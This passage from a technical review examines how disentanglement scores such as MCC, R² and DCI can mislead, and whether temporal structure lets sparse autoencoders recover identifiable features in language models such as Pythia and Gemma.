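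Zimmermann and colleagues later supported the central idea with theory, obtaining the same kind of recovery for contrastive learning, again with Laplace but not Gaussian steps. Some applications may not need this recovery, because a regression fitted on top of a representation can undo a rotation. *Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression* (2020), for example, uses Gaussian steps.

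It is less clear what happens when the assumptions are only roughly true, a question Klindt and colleagues left open. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) gives an approximate guarantee for groups of coordinates but leaves single coordinates to future work.

### An axis without units

Coordinate-wise recovery leaves the direction, zero point and units of each axis unknown, so the recovered values don't determine whether one vibration is twice as strong as another.

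Averages of a learned coordinate are unreliable too. Suppose an engineer tests two lubricants twice each, and the true vibration levels are 1 and 100 with the first and 25 and 25 with the second. The average level is higher with the first, 50.5 against 25. If the learned coordinate is the base-10 logarithm of the level, its average is lower with the first, 1.0 against 1.4. The engineer could recommend the wrong lubricant even though the representation is perfectly disentangled.

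Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, treat learned coordinates as measurements of hidden variables and ask which causal calculations remain valid. Even when the treatment and outcome are disentangled, an analyst who knows either one only up to a nonlinear function cannot estimate an average effect without more information. But the analyst can still adjust for a confounder, a variable that influences both, when it is known only up to such a function. For example, if the load on a gearbox affects both the choice of lubricant and the vibration, an engineer can compare runs with equal values of the learned coordinate, because those runs have equal loads. Several confounders don't need to be disentangled from one another, as long as their mixture is invertible.

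With coordinate-wise recovery, a safety limit on s₁ corresponds to a single value of the learned coordinate. An engineer can find that value from one reading taken exactly at the limit, and can tell which side is dangerous from a second reading. If the coordinate were s₁ + s₂ instead, the same value could be safe or unsafe depending on s₂. After retraining, the engineer has to calibrate the threshold again, because the new model may put the source on a different scale.

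### How good scores can be misleading

Researchers need the true factors to score a representation, and even then the score may not measure the property proved in the theorem. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning and found that 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. The disentanglement part of DCI comes from a model trained to predict each factor from all the coordinates, and is high if each coordinate is important for predicting only one factor.

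A nonlinear rescaling can lower the MCC considerably. If a source s is standard normal and the estimate is exp(s), their Pearson correlation is 0.76. For exp(2s) it falls to 0.27. Rank correlation avoids this problem, but it would hide a failure if the theorem promises recovery up to scale and sign.

The MCC can also be high for a mixture. Take two factors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and suppose that the learned coordinates are z₁ + 0.8z₂ and 0.8z₁ + z₂. The MCC is

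(1 + 0.8ρ) / √(1.64 + 1.6ρ),

which is 0.78 for ρ = 0, 0.90 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.98 for ρ = 0.9. The representation is equally entangled in all three cases. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of an entangled representation approaches 1 as the correlation becomes perfect. There are exceptions, though. If one coordinate is z₁ − z₂, the shared part cancels, and the score can fall instead. R² does not have this problem, but it ignores linear mixing altogether.

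Extra coordinates can also raise the MCC by chance. Each true factor is matched to the best of m candidates, so with n samples, chance alone produces a best correlation of roughly √(2 log m / n). For 4,096 coordinates and 300 samples, this is about 0.24. Joshi and colleagues found an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise in a test with half as many coordinates as samples, and they warn against using MCC whenever m/n exceeds about 0.1. That threshold is only a rough guide, because their formula gives a chance level below 0.05 for 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, where m/n is also one half. Scoring a random representation of the same size, which they also recommend, is safer.

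The disentanglement part of DCI has a different weakness, in that it can rise with the number of coordinates per factor even when every coordinate mixes the factors. For a linear mixture, Joshi and colleagues found that it rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as that number grew from 1.5 to 10. By contrast, the MCC gives a lower score to a representation that spreads one factor over several coordinates. For example, the sine and cosine of an angle together determine it, but neither correlates perfectly with it.

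Angles and categories also complicated the SlowVAE benchmarks. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, but the dataset gives the identical images different orientation labels, so no method can predict those labels. A model can also separate hearts, ellipses and squares perfectly and still get a low correlation if its order differs from the labels' arbitrary numbering. Klindt and colleagues saw this in their own results, where PCL scored higher for shape but plots showed that SlowVAE separated the shapes more clearly.

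MCC can also fail to detect missing factors. If the average covers only matched pairs, an encoder that perfectly recovers one factor out of ten and drops the rest gets an MCC of 1. R² and DCI penalise missing factors, but they can also penalise harmless omissions, such as leaving out a resistor's voltage when the current and resistance are present, because the fitted predictors may not learn that V = IR.

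Yao and colleagues propose a score called T-MEX that handles correlated factors better. For each coordinate and factor, it tests whether the two are dependent given all the other factors, then counts the disagreements with the pattern the theorem predicts. In the example above, z₁ + 0.8z₂ still depends on z₂ once z₁ is known, so T-MEX would detect the mixture at any correlation below 1. But the result depends on the power of the test, so T-MEX may miss a large leak between coordinates in a small sample and count a negligible leak as a full error in a huge one.

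These scores all measure association, which doesn't necessarily show what happens when someone changes a coordinate. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) examined features that sparse autoencoders extracted from two language models. Most features were sensitive to only one of four known concepts, such as tense or sentiment, but changing the feature most closely associated with one concept often affected several other concepts.

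### Checks without the true factors

With real data the true sources are usually unknown, so researchers compare training runs with one another. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to train the model from different random starting points and compute the MCC between the resulting representations. Klindt and colleagues used a related score to choose SlowVAE's penalty settings.

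If two runs fit the data equally well but recover different coordinates, the model may not be identifiable, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. A low MCC between runs combined with a high R² suggests that their coordinates differ only by a linear mixture.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence. PCA returns the same components every time, but in the gearbox example each component mixes both gears. A model with a false assumption can also have a unique best solution that is wrong, and every run will find it. Networks with the same design may also tend toward the same solutions, so that runs agree even when other solutions fit the data equally well.

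A control experiment can rule out some of these explanations. The researcher destroys the structure the theorem relies on, for example by shuffling the time order, and retrains the models. If the runs still agree as well as before, their agreement did not come from temporal dependence. Wang and colleagues similarly shuffled the turbulence labels in the bridge data.

A stronger check is to change one factor in the real system and watch which coordinate moves, which is how *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes naming a coordinate. An engineer could brake one gear slightly, but if the gears drive each other, both coordinates may move even in a perfect representation.

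Laboratory equipment allows such tests on a larger scale. The physical system on which CITRIS failed was an optical experiment whose control inputs were the known factors. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* tested other methods on it, from several different approaches, and none recovered the factors consistently. Most methods also failed on a synthetic version of the system, so a good score on a method's own benchmark is weak evidence that it will work on another.

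## Can temporal structure identify the features inside language models?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces an activation, a vector with 768 numbers in the small model Pythia-160m and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. To apply the theory of hidden sources, researchers treat an activation as sensor readings and the token's position as time. The hidden sources are then features such as "this is a legal text" or "the last word was plural".

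Interpretability researchers often assume that the mixing is linear, so that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. They also tend to assume that there are more features than dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, which can work if only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such features. Its encoder turns the activation x(t) into a long list of feature values z(t), most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as Dz(t), where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

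Σₜ [ ‖x(t) − Dz(t)‖² + λR(z(t)) ],

where R penalises codes with many or large entries.

With linear mixing and no superposition, temporal structure might not be necessary, because linear ICA could find the features from their non-Gaussian histograms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), linear ICA may fail because there are probably more features than dimensions and the features may not be independent. But in *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to three language models and could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components. Temporal structure would have to improve on this, for example by separating features that are nearly Gaussian or that depend on one another.

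### What an ordinary SAE assumes about time

Each term in the SAE objective involves a single token's activation, so shuffling the activations leaves the total unchanged, and some training software does shuffle them. An activation contains information about earlier tokens, because the language model used them to compute it, but the SAE does not use the order of the activations.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as an assumption about probabilities. Minimising the SAE objective is equivalent to finding the most probable codes, given Gaussian reconstruction errors and a prior distribution over codes. Since the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

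P(z(1), …, z(T)) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(z(t))).

Under this prior, the codes at different tokens are independent and identically distributed, so the number of active features has the same distribution at the start of a document as at the end.

Lubana and colleagues tested these assumptions on activations from two language models. The intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, rose steadily with position in the text but stayed nearly constant in an artificial stationary series made for comparison. Their autocorrelation also depended on position, which is direct evidence against stationarity. The preceding 500 activations explained up to 80% of the variance of the current one, though some overlap is unavoidable because even 500 unrelated vectors would span about 22% of a 2,304-dimensional space.

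A false prior does not necessarily produce false features. Comon's theorem also does not use the order of the samples, and it holds whether or not the samples depend on one another. The fixed sparsity is probably more harmful. If an SAE can use only 20 features per token and later tokens need more, it has to leave something out or divide the activations into small regions with different active features. Lubana and colleagues prove a version of the second effect, in which even neighbouring activations get different sets of features.

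Without temporal information, an SAE has to rely on sparsity to identify its features, and in practice this often fails. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared about 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features account for most of the reconstruction. In a synthetic model, some features that changed between runs still spanned the same low-dimensional subspace, which amounts to block-wise recovery.

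### A linear model with influences across tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, add temporal structure and aim for a guarantee. In their model,

x(t) = A s(t)

s(t) = Σ_τ B_τ s(t−τ) + M s(t) + ε(t).

The matrices B_τ describe how features influence features at later tokens, and M describes how features influence each other within a token. The influences within a token are assumed not to form loops. The innovations ε(t) are assumed to be independent of one another and over time.

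Their theorem, stated for one lag, builds on the nonlinear IDOL theorem. That theorem shows that each source can be recovered, up to order and an unknown, possibly nonlinear rescaling, if the pattern of influences is sparse and the past affects the sources in enough different ways. With linear mixing, the rescaling must be linear, so only the order and scale of the sources remain undetermined.

However, one of the imported conditions cannot hold when there is only one lag. It concerns the log-density of three consecutive source vectors given the one before them, which is

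log p(s(t−1) | s(t−2)) + log p(s(t) | s(t−1)) + log p(s(t+1) | s(t)).

The condition requires a list of derivatives, each taken with respect to s(t−2) and later sources, to vary in linearly independent ways. Only the first term contains s(t−2), so every derivative that also involves s(t) or s(t+1) is zero. A process with more lags can avoid this particular problem.

If there are no influences within a token, a simpler argument gives the same recovery. With one lag and a square, invertible A, the model becomes

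x(t) = A B A⁻¹ x(t−1) + A ε(t).

Regressing each activation on the previous one leaves the residual Aε(t), a linear mixture of the independent innovations ε(t). By Comon's theorem, linear ICA recovers A up to the order and scale of its columns if at most one innovation is Gaussian. Features may influence later features in any linear way, sparse or not.

When sources influence one another within a token, ICA recovers only the product A(I − M)⁻¹. Undoing this mixture gives s′ = (I − M)s, an alternative set of sources that fits equally well but whose members don't influence one another within a token. Only a preference for sparsity can then favour the true sources. In Song and colleagues' three-source simulation, the true model is sparser by one coefficient, with six nonzero coefficients to the alternative's seven.

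### The simulations

Song and colleagues train a linear encoder and decoder with penalties on reconstruction error, the absolute size of the estimated innovations, and the entries of B and M. The second penalty corresponds to assuming that the innovations follow a Laplace distribution. Song and colleagues avoid a Gaussian distribution because a rotation would leave the resulting penalty unchanged.

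In the three-source test, the linear method recovered both matrices accurately. In tests with up to 1,024 dimensions and 50 million samples each, its MCC stayed at about 0.9. IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions because it has to compute large matrices of derivatives at every training step.

The score is less informative about recovery. In the larger simulations, each source received half the value of the preceding source within the same time step. The alternative solution above would therefore estimate sᵢ − ½sᵢ₋₁ instead of sᵢ. If the other contributions to the sources are uncorrelated and have equal variance, these two quantities have a correlation of about 0.87. A method that missed every influence within a time step could score almost as well as one that recovered the sources.

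The simulated innovations also had exactly the Laplace distribution that the loss assumes. As in the first PCL simulation, the theorem doesn't cover this distribution because it has a sharp peak.

### The Pythia experiment

Song and colleagues then trained their model on activations from Pythia-160m for 50 million tokens of text, with lags of up to 20 tokens. They had to switch off shuffling in the software that supplied the activations. They compared the result with ordinary SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests:

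| Method | Reconstruction error | Probing accuracy | Absorption | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.0110 | 0.656 | 0.014 | 0.679 |
| TopK SAE | 0.0097 | 0.714 | 0.028 | 0.682 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.0108 | 0.674 | 0.014 | 0.688 |

Probing accuracy measures how well a few features predict a known concept. Absorption occurs when a specialised feature takes over part of a general feature's role, and lower is better. The explanation score measures how well a feature's automatically written description predicts when the feature is active.

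The new method scores about the same as the others. But the paper's appendix gives the same four scores for a simplified model of Gemma-2-2B that leaves out influences across tokens, so it is unclear which model the scores are for. None of these tests measures whether the features are the true sources.

In a second comparison, Song and colleagues looked for known sequences, such as "APPEALS" followed later by "AFFIRMED" in court documents. They divided the relevant entry of B by the standard deviation of all the entries. The ratio was 19.95 for their method and 0.54 for a regression fitted to ordinary SAE features. Part of this difference may come from their sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of B towards zero and so lowers the standard deviation.

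Some of the links are easy to understand, such as those from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them, but the features themselves are less clear. Song and colleagues describe feature 2592 as a geographical location in legal text, but elsewhere as marking "research", "magazine" or the JavaScript keyword "module". A single underlying source could hardly have all these meanings.

### More features than dimensions

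The theorem requires an invertible map from sources to activations. Pythia-160m has 768-dimensional activations, but Song and colleagues use 3,072 features in their main examples and 6,144 in another version. A linear map from 3,072 numbers to 768 cannot be inverted, because it sends infinitely many source vectors to the same activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes the same limitation in another linear identifiability theorem, which requires equal dimensions and therefore excludes superposition.

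Song and colleagues reply that sparse sources can still make the map invertible. This is true for source vectors with at most 384 active features each, provided every set of 768 columns of A is linearly independent. Two different vectors of this kind differ in at most 768 entries, so they cannot produce the same activation.

The theorem still does not apply, because it requires the sources to have a smooth, positive density everywhere, and sources that are usually exactly zero have no such density. A linear encoder can't perform the inversion either. If it recovered each feature when that feature was active alone, it would also have to recover every combination of features, and a linear map cannot recover 3,072 independent values from 768 numbers. But Song and colleagues also keep only the largest feature values, which makes the encoder nonlinear and may give approximate recovery.

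They did train a version with 768 features, which has the right dimensions for the theorem. But its training was less stable, so their case studies concentrated on the wider models.

### Temporal and persistent SAEs

Other researchers have added temporal structure without trying to prove that their method recovers the true features. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve 20% of the features for high-level information, such as the topic of a passage. A contrastive loss trains these features to have similar values at adjacent tokens and different values in different passages. The high-level features are also trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the remaining features fill in the details.

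The contrastive loss measures similarity by the angle between two lists of feature values. Rotating all the high-level features together leaves these angles unchanged. The loss can therefore favour a slowly changing group of features, but it cannot determine the axes within the group, so the method still relies on sparsity for that.

Bhalla and colleagues found that their features predicted the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, better than ordinary SAE features did. In Pythia-160m, replacing the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on changes lowered accuracy on these tasks by 0.07 and 0.10 but had almost no effect on the prediction of parts of speech. The contrastive loss therefore appears to be what helps with broader information.

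However, some high-level features do not change smoothly. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual features often activate at scattered positions. For example, a feature for legal argument might respond to a few decisive words, so a method that favours smoothness would tend to miss it.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn its own timescale. The encoder produces a sparse input aⱼ(t), which updates a running state:

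hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t).

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states. With λⱼ = 0.99, the effect of an input halves after about 69 tokens, while with λⱼ = 0 it lasts one token. Training raises λⱼ if retaining the feature helps reconstruct later activations.

The motivation came from ordinary SAEs, where later activations continued to point partly in a feature's direction after that feature became active. This effect faded faster in text made by joining sentences from unrelated documents. Ordinary SAE features can therefore contain temporal structure even though the training objective doesn't account for it.

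Luo and colleagues compared the methods on two language models. A lower change score means that features vary less from token to token.

| Method | Variance explained, Pythia | Change score, Pythia | Variance explained, Gemma | Change score, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE (BatchTopK) | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Temporal SAE | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

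Averaging over tokens almost guarantees lower change scores. A more informative result is that the slowest persistent features predicted the current subject nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. They also retained evidence of malicious instructions hidden in a document for longer than other features did, in tests up to 350 tokens later. But slow features were harder to explain automatically than fast ones, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.93 in Pythia.

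The results for temporal SAEs were also inconsistent. Bhalla and colleagues found that the high-level features in Pythia changed less than the low-level ones, with scores of 0.09 and 0.17. Luo and colleagues' replication found the opposite, with scores of 0.18 for the high-level features and 0.11 for the low-level ones.

Lubana and colleagues take a third approach, Temporal Feature Analysis, which uses attention to express part of each activation in terms of the preceding text and describes the remainder with a sparse code. The first part tracked events in stories and the grammar of misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat" better than ordinary SAE features did. The method assumes independence over time only for the remainder, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this assumption may be false.

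None of the three methods has a recovery guarantee. The persistent SAE is the closest to a model that could have one, because each feature depends only on its own past. If D were square and the inputs aⱼ(t) were non-Gaussian and independent of one another and over time, regression followed by ICA would recover the features. But the experiments used 16,384 features, and training did not make the inputs independent.

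Without an identifiability guarantee, better predictions do not show that a method has recovered the true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat recovery, interpretability, faithfulness to the model's computation and practical usefulness as separate outcomes. They point out that researchers can compare features with a known answer only in synthetic data. Even there, recovery can depend heavily on the settings. In one experiment with 128 true features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50.

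### Do extracted features separate known concepts?

Researchers can approximate a known answer by generating text with labelled concepts. Mueller and colleagues used an artificial grammar to produce about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared the SAEs with probes, classifiers trained on the concept labels.

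Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. A classifier generally needed about ten features to reach its full accuracy. The probes had clearly higher MCCs than the SAEs until the concepts became almost perfectly correlated.

The researchers also measured the side effects of changing a feature. They defined selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on the other concepts. ReLU SAEs in Pythia averaged about 0.3, so the side effects together were more than three times as large as the intended effect. TopK SAEs reached 0.84 when the concepts were only weakly correlated, but their combined side effects were still larger than the intended effect.

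Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of texts, scored between 0.29 and 0.50. They have an identifiability guarantee, but even so they did not provide selective control. This can happen because one feature affects several concepts later in the model. Interactions between features do not explain the result, since changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

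The researchers set each feature to five times its largest value in the training data, and smaller edits might have fewer side effects. The study also covered only four concepts, and it did not test temporal SAEs, so it does not show whether temporal training would help.

### Do language models meet the recovery conditions?

Lubana and colleagues showed that stationarity fails in language models, but this is one of the easier problems. The theory requires stationarity mainly when there is only one recording, and a language-model researcher can compare the same position across millions of documents. Changes with position could even help, as changing speeds did with the gearbox.

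The activations contain no sensor noise, and the model's weights stay the same throughout the text. But invertibility is plausible only if there are no more features than dimensions, or if the features are sparse enough for a different kind of theorem to apply, and the number of true features is unknown. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses recovery with more features than dimensions, but assumes that the true features are independent and identically distributed.

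Smooth densities are a worse fit for language model activations. Text consists of discrete tokens, and the preceding text and the current token together determine the activation. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so given the preceding text, the next activation can take at most 256,000 values. A smooth density may still be a useful approximation when many different texts are pooled, but no one has shown that the recovery proofs still hold under that approximation.

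Discrete tokens also conflict with independence. The sources cannot be independent series, because features for a topic and its vocabulary occur together. The weaker assumption, that they are independent given the past, fails too. A new token chosen from 256,000 adds at most 18 bits of information, whereas 3,072 features that each switched on independently with a probability of 1% would carry about 248 bits. So either the earlier text almost completely determines most features, or many features change together when a new token arrives. The IDOL theorem allows only sparse dependence within a time step.

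Non-Gaussianity is the most promising condition. Liu and Han found that the ICA components in all three models had much heavier tails than random directions. They measured this at single tokens, which can help separate a linear mixture but does not establish the kind of temporal dependence that the 2017 theorem needs. Components that relied on more of the preceding text tended to be closer to Gaussian, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Temporal information could be useful for these components, since even Gaussian sources can be separated in a linear mixture if their autocorrelations differ. The wide range of timescales in persistent SAEs suggests that the autocorrelations might differ. But most features in these SAEs were fast, and memory provides little information about a feature that lasts only one or two tokens.

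### How far the theory can transfer

The theory is most likely to apply to a modest version of the problem. A researcher could look for no more features than one layer has dimensions, assume linear mixing, and use both non-Gaussian innovations and differences in timescale. Regression and ICA would then recover the features up to order and scale, even if the features influenced one another across tokens. Data are plentiful, and the researcher can change the text to test whether a feature responds as expected.

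Its main weakness is the assumption that features evolve according to a fixed matrix B_τ, which assigns the same influence to a given lag everywhere. Attention lets a language model select whichever earlier tokens matter in a particular text, so "AFFIRMED" may depend on a word five tokens back in one document and fifty in another. The residuals from a linear regression would then contain predictable structure as well as new information, and ICA could separate them into stable components that are still not the sources. Even the linear argument does not apply when there are thousands more features than dimensions.

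The evidence so far supports using time to separate slowly changing information from information about the current word, which is a weaker result than identifying individual features. Temporal and persistent SAEs both do this to some extent, though neither has a proof. Within the slow group, the choice of individual features still depends on sparsity, and in ordinary SAEs that choice can vary considerably between training runs.
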